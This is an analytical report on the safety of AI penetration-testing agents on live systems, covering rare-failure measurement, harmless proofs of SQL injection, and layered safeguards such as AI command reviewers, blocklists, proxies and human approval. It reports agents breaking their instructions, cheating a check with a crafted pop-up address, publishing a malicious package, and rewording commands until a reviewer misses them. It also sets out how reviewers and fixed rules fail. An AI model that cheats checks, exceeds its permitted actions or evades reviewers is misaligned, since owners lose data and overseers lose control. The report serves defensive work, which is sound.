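The main weakness is that the same check usually both blocks destructive commands and counts them. If it misses one, the command runs and isn't recorded, so the accidents that most need explaining are missing from the data. Reading a random sample of approved commands hardly helps, because if one in ten million is destructive, a sample of 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. It would be better to look for the damage itself, by comparing the number of rows in each table before and after a test, and to read only the commands that could have changed something.

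Common near misses may also have different causes from rare disasters. An agent that has learned to stop dropping tables will have fewer near misses, but it may be as likely as before to overwrite a day's orders by restoring an old backup.

Despite these problems, near misses are probably the best evidence a testing company can collect, because they come from its own agent on its clients' systems. If the agent proposes destructive actions at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company could use near misses to measure that rate to within about 20% in a year. Near misses can't show that the combined rate for the agent and its safeguards is one in a billion, because that rate also depends on the destructive actions the safeguards fail to detect.

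### Putting temptation in the way

If destructive commands are rare in ordinary tests, testers can set up situations that make them more likely. A practice shop might pass an order number to a `DELETE` statement, or keep its pictures in the same upload folder as the agent's own file. After each run, a program counts the remaining orders and pictures, and testers reset the shop. OpenAI's avoidance test works on the same principle.

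Traps make failures frequent enough to compare across models. Telling a 12% failure rate from a 17% one takes roughly 800 tasks per model, which is feasible, so a company could run the same traps on every new model and refuse to deploy one that did worse.

Turning the result into a real-world rate is much harder, because nobody knows how often real commands involve similar traps. If an agent falls for 17% of the traps in the test, and one real command in 10,000 involves a similar one, the real rate would be about 1 in 59,000 commands. If only one in a million did, the rate would be a hundred times lower. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought of in advance.

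Developers can spoil these tests by training on similar examples. GPT-5.3-Codex was trained to leave a simulated user's edits alone, then tested on whether it preserved a user's changes. The training may have made it more careful in general, or only about edits. Agents can also memorise published tests. In a 2026 benchmark that He and colleagues describe, researchers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success rates fell by 29% once those cases were removed. Traps should therefore be private and change often.

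So tests that tempt agents with traps are good for rejecting bad agents. A score of 0.83 is ample reason not to rely on a model's own restraint. A perfect score on 3,000 traps would be decent evidence that the agent falls for fewer than 1 in 1,000 traps of that kind, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### Extrapolating from rare outputs

An agent that doesn't propose a deletion in a test may still have had some chance of proposing one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same situation might lead to a harmless command 9,999 times and a destructive one once. A single test would almost certainly miss the destructive command, but a tester can ask the agent for its next command thousands of times without executing any of the answers.

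Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this into a forecasting method. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad output, for example by sampling many answers. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. The curve is based on a pattern they found in the data. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by about the same factor, where p is the chance that the riskiest prompt produces a bad output.

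Suppose the testing company saves 1,000 situations from past tests and samples the agent's next command many times in each. The first two rows below are what it might measure, and the other three follow from the pattern:

| Number of situations | −log p for the riskiest | Chance of a destructive command there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1 in 180 |
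| 100,000 | 3.9 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 1 in 18 |

This agent would probably propose nothing destructive if tested once in each of the 1,000 situations. But a million situations would include one where it proposes something destructive about once in 18 attempts.

The method worked reasonably well in tests by Jones and colleagues, which covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions. When they used 900 of the dangerous requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and only 34% were too low, the dangerous direction. But the company cares most about the chance of at least one bad output anywhere, and forecasts of that chance from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.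 With an error that size, an accident expected once every 20 years could happen every year.

The largest extrapolation they checked was a factor of 1,000. The imaginary company runs ten million commands a year, so it would need about 10,000 saved situations to stay within that range, which seems feasible. Sampling would be the expensive part, because to detect a chance of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to sample the agent's next command tens of thousands of times in each of the riskier situations and judge which of those commands were destructive.

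Jones and colleagues also assumed that the prompts used for testing resemble those in later use. Saved situations from real tests should be more realistic than invented ones, and a model may be less likely to recognise them as a test. OpenAI similarly replays past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the last reply. In a check on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, but the errors were larger for rare categories. Saved situations also cannot include a new client's unusual database.

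Nobody seems to have tried the forecasting method on agents that exploit live systems. If it works there, it could estimate the risk of failures 100 to 1,000 times rarer than a test can measure directly, a bigger gain than any practical increase in the number of tests would bring. Until someone checks, a company should treat a high forecast as a reason to hold the agent back, but shouldn't remove a safeguard because of a low one.

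## How can an agent prove a flaw without doing damage?

A testing company can't easily show that its agent almost never drops a database table, but it can give the agent less reason to try. Testers can usually prove a flaw with a harmless proof, which changes nothing of value on the target. Sprocket Security wants agents to use "the least sufficient action" and then stop. Which action is sufficient depends on what the owner needs to know. Making the target pause for five seconds may be enough to show that a flaw exists, but it shows almost nothing about what an attacker could do with the flaw.

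### A ladder of proofs

For SQL injection and remote code execution, a tester can climb a ladder of proofs, most of them more convincing than the one before:

| Proof | SQL injection | Remote code execution | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The database pauses | The server pauses | Whether something else slowed the reply |
| Version string | The database returns its version | The server returns its operating system's version | Whether the agent guessed it or read it elsewhere |
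| Computed value | The database multiplies two numbers | The server multiplies two numbers | Whether an attacker could reach anything valuable |
| Planted marker | The agent reads a secret from a test table | The agent reads a secret from a test file | Whether an attacker could change data or reach other machines |

The agent sends `3 AND SLEEP(5)` instead of `3` to the web shop's order page to cause a delay. If the shop uses MySQL and the database runs the added text, the reply comes five seconds late. But a busy server can also reply late. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk about XBOW's agents, describes a better test. The agent supplies two requests, one with a one-second pause and one with a five-second pause. Ordinary code with no AI then replays both and measures the difference in response time.

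MySQL's `SLEEP` returns 0 when the pause ends, and the database treats 0 as false, so a condition that joins it with `AND` matches no rows. If the same input also reaches a `DELETE`, the database pauses and deletes nothing, whereas the always-true condition would have emptied the table.

A version string shows that the agent can read information from the database as well as slow it down. However, some servers display their version in error messages, and a model can guess a common version. Intigriti is a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Its *Hacker tools sqlmap finding sqli like a pro* tells researchers to show impact only with a pause or a database version, because the database's contents are private.

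A computed value is harder to fake. The agent might ask the database to multiply 7,919 by 6,841. If the page displays 54,173,879, it can't be repeating the agent's input, because the answer wasn't in the request. The agent still has to check that the target machine did the calculation. Dolan-Gavitt shows a false finding in which a quoting mistake made an agent read its own machine's password file. A similar mistake could make the agent's machine do the multiplication before sending the request. Inspecting the request would reveal this, because it would already contain the answer.

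A planted marker is a secret that the owner puts where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* suggests a long random identifier, stored in a small test table to prove SQL injection or in a file outside the website's public folder to prove remote code execution. The test receives only the marker's location and a hash, which can confirm the right answer without revealing it. So the agent can't copy the answer from its instructions and has practically no chance of guessing it.

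Reading a marker from a file doesn't prove remote code execution, because some flaws let an attacker read files but not run commands. The agent could prove that it can run commands by making the server return the marker's text backwards. XBOW also tells owners to make the file readable by every account on the machine, so reading it doesn't show that the agent has any special privileges.

Markers also take some work. The owner has to write one to the live system before the test, and XBOW recommends removing it afterwards and using a new one next time. XBOW calls its markers canaries, but CodeWall, which also sells testing agents, uses the word in *Validate with canaries* for a flaw that the owner plants to check whether the agent finds it. Forgetting to remove a planted flaw would be much worse than forgetting to remove a marker.

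Once the agent has read the marker, it should stop. Reading the customer table would add almost no evidence of the flaw and would expose real people's data.

### What the companies say they do

The descriptions below come from the companies, and outsiders have published little to confirm them. To prove SQL injection, XBOW triggers a one-time pause that delays only its own request, and AWS retrieves the database's version string. However, Fan found that AWS's agent sometimes used `DROP TABLE` anyway.

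XBOW also lets owners choose what happens after the first proof. A separate "impact agent" can investigate how an attacker might exploit a significant finding, and XBOW's *Impact demonstration* describes three levels:

| Level | What happens after XBOW confirms a SQL injection |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing further |
| Moderate | The agent investigates whether the flaw lets it read tables or run commands on the server |
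| Deep | The agent looks for passwords and tries to get into other machines |

Moderate is the default setting, and XBOW calls it appropriate for most production environments. XBOW therefore goes further than the ladder by default. If a SQL injection lets the agent run commands on the shop's database server, a Moderate test may use a flaw in one page to take control of a program with far more privileges. This doesn't necessarily damage anything, but it gives the agent more ways to cause damage.

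XBOW recommends Off for systems that can't tolerate any activity after the first detection, and Deep only where the owner has explicitly authorised work across several systems. All three levels cost the same, so an owner doesn't save money by choosing a shallower one.

CodeWall's *Production Safety* makes the broader promise that its exploits cause no lasting damage and that its agent tracks its changes and can reverse them. It still advises customers to run the first test on staging and to try "standard" depth before "thorough". That is good advice, particularly because reversing a change can destroy newer data.

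### Older tools had similar rules

Security testers were separating harmless proofs from dangerous ones long before they had AI agents. sqlmap, a free program that automates SQL injection, has a risk setting that controls which tests it runs. The setting existed by January 2011, when one of the developers answered a user's question about it in *Rate of attack with top level --level and --risk* (Bernardo D. A. G., 2011).

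An older edition of the sqlmap manual describes the tests at risk level 1 as innocuous for most SQL injection flaws. Level 2 adds tests that delay the database by making it do heavy work. Tests built on `OR` are reserved for level 3 because in an `UPDATE` statement they can change every row in the table, which is "certainly not what the attacker wants". The default is still level 1, according to Debian's manual page for sqlmap, so a careless user won't run the `OR` tests unless they raise the level. An agent that writes its own injections has no such default, and one that uses sqlmap can raise the level by adding a few characters to its command.

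Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, gives each exploit one of seven ranks based on its reliability and likely effect on the target. An "excellent" exploit never crashes the service it attacks, while a "low" one fails more than half the time on common platforms. Testers can set a minimum rank, and Rapid7 (2009), the company behind Metasploit, recommended doing so partly to reduce crashes. In Rapid7's example, the minimum is "excellent", and Metasploit blocks a Windows exploit with a lower rank.

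Rapid7 (2012) described exploits ranked "excellent", the top rank, as safe to use on production systems, and included SQL injection among them. This makes sense if the concern is crashes, but a top-ranked SQL injection exploit could still delete every order in a shop's database while the database keeps running.

Metasploit later began requiring more detailed labels. Its *Definition of module reliability side effects and stability* has separate labels for leaving files on the target, changing its settings, locking accounts and producing physical effects such as heat, but none specifically for deleting records. These conventions were meant for exploits whose effects somebody had already studied, but an agent may invent an exploit during a test, before anyone can rank or label it.

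### Where harmless proofs fall short

An agent can prove some flaws only by writing data to the target. To prove the flaw in the web shop's upload page, for example, it has to upload a file. To limit the risk, it can upload a program that only prints a computed value, give the file a unique name, and delete only that file afterwards.

Cache poisoning is another example. Many websites keep copies of recent pages in a cache to serve them faster, and this flaw lets an attacker put an error page there that other visitors then receive. Dolan-Gavitt describes a check that stores an error page in the cache and then requests it again. To protect visitors, the check adds a random value to its requests, so the cache stores the error page under an address that no visitor would request.

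Markers help less with flaws that let an attacker change data. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that planted secrets suit flaws that break confidentiality. To check whether one customer can delete another's address, a tester needs two test accounts and a dummy address to delete. Even then, judging the result can require understanding how the shop should work. Only 15 of the 54 vulnerability types in XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* have a fixed, non-AI check. XBOW relies on AI agents to confirm the other 39 and acknowledges that these agents can produce false alarms.

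An SQL injection flaw may also be inside a statement that writes data. *Exploiting insert into SQL injections* (Vanhoef, 2011) describes a flaw in an `INSERT`, which adds a row to a table. Vanhoef could extract information using delays, but on that website it was faster to make the database include the information in an error message. Using errors may also do less damage, because an `INSERT` that fails usually adds no row, while one that only pauses may add a junk record each time.

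A request can do damage even if what the agent adds to it is harmless. If the flaw is in the shop's checkout form, a request that adds a five-second pause may also place an order. Replaying two requests to confirm the flaw can place two more. AWS says its agent replays the steps of a finding when no fixed check is available. Those cases include many of the flaws where repeating a step is most likely to have consequences. XBOW advises owners to block irreversible operations such as payments, although this makes the test less thorough.

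Proving a flaw with a delay can also cause damage. Microsoft's *Time-Based Blind SQL Injection with Heavy Queries* explains how an attacker can create a delay without a sleep command, by writing a query so inefficient that the database takes a long time to answer it. This delay comes from load on the server, which may also slow it down for customers.

Even a simple pause can go wrong. If the agent sends `3 OR SLEEP(5)`, MySQL may pause once for every row that isn't order 3. With the four orders in the earlier example, this takes about 15 seconds. With four million orders, it would take more than seven months unless something stopped the query first. A few such queries could tie up every database connection the shop has.

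Proving a flaw can also require many delays. In time-based blind SQL injection, the agent can't see the database's version string, so it asks yes-or-no questions and makes the database pause when the answer is yes. At seven questions per character, a six-character version takes about 42 questions. If half the answers are yes and each pause lasts five seconds, sqlmap's default, the pauses add up to 105 seconds. That is tolerable for a version string, but reading a customer table this way would take far too many pauses.

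### Stop at the first proof, or go deeper?

Those who want more proof worry about false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt compares looking for flaws to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags about 10,000 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease. Real flaws are also rare, so an agent that only gives its opinion on each suspicious page would overwhelm the owner with false reports.

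Agents can also pass a check without finding a flaw. One of XBOW's checks opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message, which was meant to show that the agent could run its own code on the target's page. The agent passed by supplying an address that was itself a line of code for showing a pop-up. Dolan-Gavitt considers markers fairly resistant to this kind of cheating because the agent can't predict a random identifier.

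This is a good argument for stronger proof, but not for going deeper into the system. A marker is about as convincing as a copy of the whole customer table, and the agent can read it without touching any customer's data. Demanding stronger proof can also hide real flaws. In Dolan-Gavitt's example of a flaw that lets an attacker read files, accepting a request that returns one well-known file produces more false alarms, while requiring a program that can fetch any file misses more real flaws.

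The more serious reason to go deeper is to learn how much damage an attacker could do. If the web shop has two SQL injection flaws, both may pass the delay test even though one uses an account that can only read product names and the other uses an account that can delete every order. A developer with time to fix only one this week needs to know which is more dangerous. Metasploit's older convention leans towards this kind of proof. Under its contributor guidelines, exploits "should result in a shell", a command line on the target, while separate modules handle taking further privileges or data.

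An agent can often learn what damage a flaw would allow by reading permissions instead of using them. For example, sqlmap can show which database account the application uses, whether that account is an administrator and what privileges it has. If the account has permission to drop tables, the owner can assume that an attacker could drop them.

An agent can learn much less about chains of flaws from permissions. The web server's settings file might contain a password that also opens the backup server, and the owner may have forgotten this. An agent that stopped at the first proof would miss it, though a Deep test could find it. Still, the agent can report that it found a password without trying it everywhere, and the owner can often check where the password works.

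Reporting rules can push an agent to exploit a flaw further than it needs to. Sprocket Security wants agents to stop at proof, but it also wants severity ratings to reflect the impact they demonstrated. Taken literally, this gives the second SQL injection a low rating until someone deletes data. AWS hides unverified findings by default, so the owner may never see a flaw that has no safe proof. Sprocket Security does allow agents to report a finding as "probable", and a clearly labelled one would be better than a destructive confirmation.

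On a live system, stopping at the first solid proof of a flaw seems the better default, because the owner can order a deeper test later but can't undo a deletion. XBOW's levels give owners some control, but they have to choose one for the whole assessment before they know what it will find. It would be safer for the owner to decide again once the agent has found a flaw, when they can consider that flaw and the machine it affects.

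### Replaying the exploit on a copy

The owner can also get both kinds of evidence by splitting the test between the live shop and a copy. The agent proves the flaw on the live shop with a pause or a marker, then replays the exploit on the copy and goes as far as the owner allows. If `DROP TABLE orders` works on the copy, the owner learns what an attacker could do without losing any live orders.

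Agents can also make far more attempts on copies. XBOW planted markers in software packages from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, and attacked each package 100 times for every type of flaw it was looking for. Dolan-Gavitt says this produced 174 reported vulnerabilities. One of them, in a demonstration version of a mapping program, was also present on real servers.

Testing on a copy can produce false positives or miss real flaws, though. Dolan-Gavitt advises changing the default passwords on copies, because otherwise many of the agent's "successes" come from logging in as an administrator. He also recommends closing unnecessary network ports, since models are good at exploiting services that nobody meant to expose. A real shop might have neither weakness. If the copy lacks the live shop's old plug-ins or forgotten passwords, the agent could miss the most important exploit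 chain.

The result of `DROP TABLE` on the copy applies to the live system only if the database account also has the same permissions on both. The agent can check this by reading the account's permissions on each.

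## What can stop a harmful command before it runs?

At the end of a test on the web shop, an agent has to remove three dummy customers it created. It is logged in to the database with the shop's own account, and there it finds a stored procedure, a small program that lives in the database and runs when someone calls it by name. The agent proposes this command:

`CALL purge_test_data()`

A developer wrote the procedure years ago to reset the staging copy. It empties the `orders` table, and nobody ever removed it from production. (This example is invented too.)

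XBOW and Horizon3.ai describe layers of checks that such a command has to pass. XBOW gives its agents written instructions, uses a command reviewer and fixed rules to check each proposed command, and limits which hosts the agent can reach. Some companies also ask a person to approve the riskiest steps, but the command above could get through all of these checks.

### Written instructions

Every prompt that XBOW sends its agents includes safety instructions, for example telling them to avoid destructive actions. Instructions are easy to write and can cover requirements that are hard to put into code, like "be gentle with the checkout". They probably prevent many harmful commands, because an agent that follows them never proposes those commands.

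But an agent can break its instructions, as the PocketOS agent did by its own account. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a written rules file and with a gate, software that refuses forbidden requests. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the agent OpenCode, which tried seven times in one step. The paper credits the agents for the low number of attempts and the gate for blocking them all. Sprocket Security similarly says that an agent told not to do something "probably will not" do it, while a control in code makes it impossible.

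An agent can also do damage while following its instructions as it interprets them. The shop's agent treats its actions as cleanup of its own work, so an instruction to "avoid destructive actions" doesn't stop it.

### The command reviewer

XBOW's reviewer is a separate AI model that checks each proposed command for risks including destructive operations, changes to accounts, disrupted sessions and activity outside the scope. It also checks the command against any restrictions the owner has typed in. According to XBOW, the reviewer sees the proposed action but not the agent's reasons for it. An agent that mistakes a live shop for an exercise therefore can't use that reasoning to persuade the reviewer.

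A filter made for chatbots would be a poor way to stop harmful commands. T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, argue that existing safeguards rely on three assumptions that don't hold for an exploiting agent: a human is supervising, the input is trusted and the output is only text. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, provide some support from other kinds of work, such as refunds and software releases. They presented each operation in four contexts, two where the agent had permission and two where it didn't. Qwen3Guard, a filter that looks for unsafe content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden cases. Two other reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly.

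Those two perfect scores are encouraging, but every case included the evidence needed to decide it. In a penetration test, that evidence may be missing. For example, the text of `CALL purge_test_data()` doesn't show what the procedure does, so a reviewer that has been told the agent is cleaning up will probably approve the command.

Showing the reviewer everything has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the results mainly to keep out prompt injection, and the reviewer was worse at catching overstepping when it could see both the explanations and the results. But if the shop's agent had printed the procedure's code a minute earlier, a reviewer of this kind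 wouldn't have seen it.

It would be better to have ordinary code fetch the relevant facts. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer now receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard a programmer's uncommitted work. A testing company could look up what a stored procedure does and how many rows are in the tables it changes. That would help with this command, but not with a hidden query behind a web page, which nobody outside the shop can look up.

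### How often reviewers are wrong

No testing company seems to have published its reviewer's error rate on live systems. On ScopeJudge, Caldwell and colleagues' benchmark of hacking agents, the best automated reviewer scored an F1 of 0.66, compared with an expert reference of 0.78.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of blocked commands that deserved it, and recall is the share of bad commands that the reviewer blocked. The formula is

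`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

A reviewer's F1 score combines its precision and recall, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. If there are 80 bad commands and a reviewer blocks 100 commands, 60 of them bad, its precision is 0.6 (60 of 100), its recall is 0.75 (60 of 80) and its F1 is about 0.67. A reviewer with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6 has the same F1 but misses 40% of the bad commands instead of 25%. Recall is therefore the more useful measure for an owner who mainly fears losing a database.

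More detailed test results are available for reviewers of coding agents' actions. OpenAI's reviewer judges actions that its Codex agent asks to run outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this reviewer on artificial cases of overstepping and on real requests that users had approved. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Anthropic's reviewer in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. This account is second-hand, so its numbers deserve some caution.

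| Test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| BestHub, stress test | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate in the stress test is much higher partly because Claude Code is designed to edit files inside its own project without review. But the reviewer still missed 70% of the bad actions that were sent to it. The miss rate clearly depends heavily on how tempting the test cases are.

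In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This could be a bigger problem in penetration testing, where the owner has permitted an attack and the reviewer has to determine how far that permission extends.

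### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a check in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same command. A rule that blocks `DROP TABLE` will block it whatever reasons the agent gives. Engineers can also test the rule exhaustively, which they can't do with a language model. XBOW uses such rules in case its reviewer makes a mistake, and the Cloud Security Alliance wants destructive commands put on a blocklist that agents can't bypass.

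A rule of this kind matches text, so it can miss commands that do the same damage in different words. `CALL purge_test_data()` contains neither `DROP` nor `DELETE`. An agent can also put a deletion inside a script and then run the script, or send the always-true condition to a page that deletes orders. Adding more words to the list soon blocks harmless actions too. A crude rule against "drop" would stop the agent from searching the shop for drop earrings.

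Some approval rules depend on how a tool's developer labels it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an outside tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting labels, but it doesn't cover a destructive tool whose developer forgot the label.

The alternative is an allowlist, which names the permitted actions and blocks everything else. The procedure wouldn't be on it, so the command would fail. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) requires an allowlist outside the model even at its lowest tier. Allowlists don't suit exploiting agents well, though, because much of an agent's value comes from trying things that nobody listed. Allowing a general tool such as Python gives the agent more freedom, but then the list permits almost anything. Anthropic found that 5% of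 Claude Code's active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for tools like Python that were nearly as broad. Claude Code now ignores such rules when its reviewer is on.

Horizon3.ai combines the two approaches. Its *Safety and Impact* explains that a model assesses the risk of each action and ordinary code enforces the result. The agent therefore can't ignore a refusal, but the code will let a harmful action run if the model mistakenly approves it.

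### Network limits

XBOW sends its agents' traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. If an agent looks up the address of a website outside the permitted set, it gets no answer and can't connect. XBOW fixes the scope at launch, so the agent can't extend it. The company points out that its proxy would have kept Claude Mythos 5 from reaching PyPI, where it published its malicious package. This seems right. Mythos 5 was mistaken about where it was, and network limits work well in such cases because they don't depend on what the agent believes.

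The list of permitted hosts can still contain mistakes. XBOW automatically sorts a shop's domains, marking the shop's own as open to attack and other companies' as open only to visits. An automatic system could easily misclassify a payment page that has an address under the shop's name but runs on the payment processor's servers. Owners can correct the list before the test if they know which company runs each host.

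A proxy on the agent's side may also miss connections the agent makes after a successful exploit. When the agent runs a command on the shop's server, any new connection starts from that server, not from the agent's machine. A login to the shop's backup server can therefore look to the proxy like more traffic to the shop. Blocking that login requires limits inside the shop's network or a check on the command itself.

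Network limits don't prevent damage on a host the agent is allowed to attack. The database holding `purge_test_data`, for example, is in scope. In the simulated water plant where Ho measured 17% availability, the instructions explicitly put every service on the host in scope.

Testing can even remove a network check the owner already has. Many shops use a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. Horizon3.ai recommends letting the test's traffic past the firewall when the goal is to examine the application behind it. That makes the test more thorough, but the firewall might have been the only thing that would have stopped an always-true condition from reaching the delete page.

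### Human approval

Terra Security lets its agents carry out reconnaissance and harmless tests by themselves, but refers database writes and other live-system changes to a human tester. Unlike the other layers, a person may remember what `purge_test_data` was for, or think to call the shop and ask.

People who approve an agent's commands can stop a harmful one only if they are paying attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

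Anthropic published the study to justify making its reviewer the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so mistakes had little consequence for them. A professional tester responsible for a client's database should do better. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits Anthropic's data on real users, who approve 97% of such requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, so people seem to read more carefully when a question is about the work as a whole.

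The number of questions therefore matters as much as who answers them. Terra describes 95% of testing as repetitive work for the agent. If the other 5% of a 2,000-command test went to a person, they would face 100 decisions, twice the number after which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing anything. OWASP's standard requires a human decision before irreversible actions from its lowest tier. It only recommends measures against alert fatigue, and only from the next tier up. This is odd, because requiring a human decision offers little protection without those measures.

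The wording of the approval request matters too. At the end of a long day, most people would approve "Remove test data by running `purge_test_data`?", but almost nobody would approve the same command if the request said "This will delete four million orders".

### Pausing the test and stopping the agent

XBOW also monitors the target during a test. Ordinary code checks whether the site responds, whether the agents' logins still work and whether the site has begun to limit or block their requests. If the code finds a problem, the agents stop until the target recovers. The agents don't decide whether to stop, which is sensible given how persistent some agents have been.

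A pause works best against damage that builds up, such as an overload or a growing number of locked accounts. It can't undo the command that triggered it, and some damage never triggers it. After `purge_test_data` runs, the shop's pages load and customers can log in, but their orders are gone. An owner could add a check for a sharp drop in the number of orders, but some would already be missing when it triggered the pause.

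XBOW automatically resumes the test once it can confirm that the target is healthy. The agent should then be required to skip any request that caused a crash.

Sprocket Security wants agents to pause in other situations too, including when they get an unexpected level of access. This could have helped the shop by stopping the agent when it first logged in with an account that can delete orders, before anything went wrong. Horizon3.ai's customers can pause or end a test from a menu, but somebody has to be watching the test.

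Some systems also stop agents that repeatedly propose blocked actions. When XBOW's reviewer blocks a command, the agent is told of the restriction and makes a new plan, but it is shut down if it keeps proposing unacceptable actions. Claude Code stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and prompts the user to take over.

A reviewer that blocks most destructive commands can still let one through if the agent keeps rewording it. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of destructive commands and each verdict is independent. An agent that tries up to five versions of the same command then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting one through. Stopping the agent after three refusals lowers this to 27%, which is still far above the 10% for a single attempt. It would be safer for the reviewer to remember what it has refused and treat a rewording as the same request.

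Agents built on different models react differently to refusals. Ziegler and Knorps report in *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe* that agents using xAI's Grok 4.5 ran into XBOW's safety blocks at least as often as agents using several other models, but almost never had to be shut down. Agents using some other models met fewer blocks but pushed harder against them. The post gives no numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear. A shutdown rule that depends on refusals also can't stop an agent whose mistakes the reviewer approves.

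### What the layers add up to

The imaginary testing company from earlier has an agent that proposes one bad command in every 100,000. Suppose the company adds two layers, one that misses 10% of bad commands and one that misses 5%. If they fail independently, both miss the same bad command 0.5% of the time, and the rate of bad commands that run falls to 5 in 100 million.

The layers may also fail together. In the worst case, every command that gets past the better layer would have got past the other one as well. The weaker layer then adds nothing, and the rate is 5 in 10 million:

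| Situation | Rate per command | Expected in 10 million commands |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Two layers that fail together | 5 in 10 million | 5 |
| Two layers that fail independently | 5 in 100 million | 0.5 |
| The strict target | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

Even the better result is 50 times the strict target, and the worse one is 500 times.

The clean-up command shows how several safeguards can fail for the same reason. The agent, the reviewer and the person approving the command all lacked information about what the procedure does, and the fixed rules didn't account for it either. A second reviewer with the same information would probably have approved the command too.

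In Anthropic's experiment, human testers were a weaker backup to the reviewer than their overall record suggested, because the commands that fooled the reviewer tended to fool them too. The reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, but they caught 6.

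If one in 100,000 proposed commands is destructive, the layers together can miss only one in 10,000 of those to keep the rate that run to one in a billion. To show this by the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 destructive proposals in a row without a miss, which would take about 300 years at 100 a year.

On these numbers, prevention alone can reduce 100 destructive commands a year to between five a year and one every two years. That is a large improvement for fairly modest effort, but the remaining number isn't near zero. Further protection has to come from the owner's ability to recover and from keeping the agent away from data whose loss would be unacceptable.

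### Useful tests that get blocked

Every layer also stops some harmless commands. In Anthropic's two-stage reviewer, a quick filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced the share of ordinary actions stopped to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

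In a test of 2,000 commands, those rates mean about 170 mistaken blocks with the filter alone and 8 with both stages. Which is better depends on what the agent does after a block. If it looks for another way, 170 blocks may be tolerable. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex went on to an acceptable solution after more than half of its refusals. An exploiting agent might switch from dropping a table to causing a five-second pause, in which case the block has improved the test.

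Even the lower rate is a problem if a person has to check each block. Over 10 million commands, a reviewer with these error rates would block 40,000 harmless commands and about 83 destructive ones. Only about one block in 480 would be justified, so a person who approved every blocked command without reading it would almost always be right.

Adding reviewers can greatly increase false refusals. When Jing and colleagues tested a second set of 1,215 requests, one reviewer wrongly approved a single request. A second reviewer caught that mistake but also rejected 171 allowed requests that the first had approved. The researchers warn that people who meet too many false refusals may switch the protection off or give the agent broader permissions.

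A reviewer can also seem safe when a fault makes it refuse most operations. In one test, a small model had to give its verdict in a complicated format, and software treated any unreadable answer as a refusal. No forbidden operation got through, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. When software forced the model to use the right format, it still stopped every forbidden operation and let 71 of the permitted ones through. A testing company that counted only the destructive commands it stopped wouldn't have noticed the difference.

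The most serious result for the owner is a flaw that the agent never looked for. Ziegler and Knorps argue that a model that never comes near a boundary may also miss the paths that lead to serious flaws. They work on a product that supplies the boundaries, but the point is reasonable, since a shop's most dangerous flaws are often close to its payments and customer records. Horizon3.ai shows customers which parts of an application its product skipped as too risky, so they can decide whether to include them next time. Every testing company should do this, because a checkout page the agent never tried produces the same empty list of findings as a secure one.

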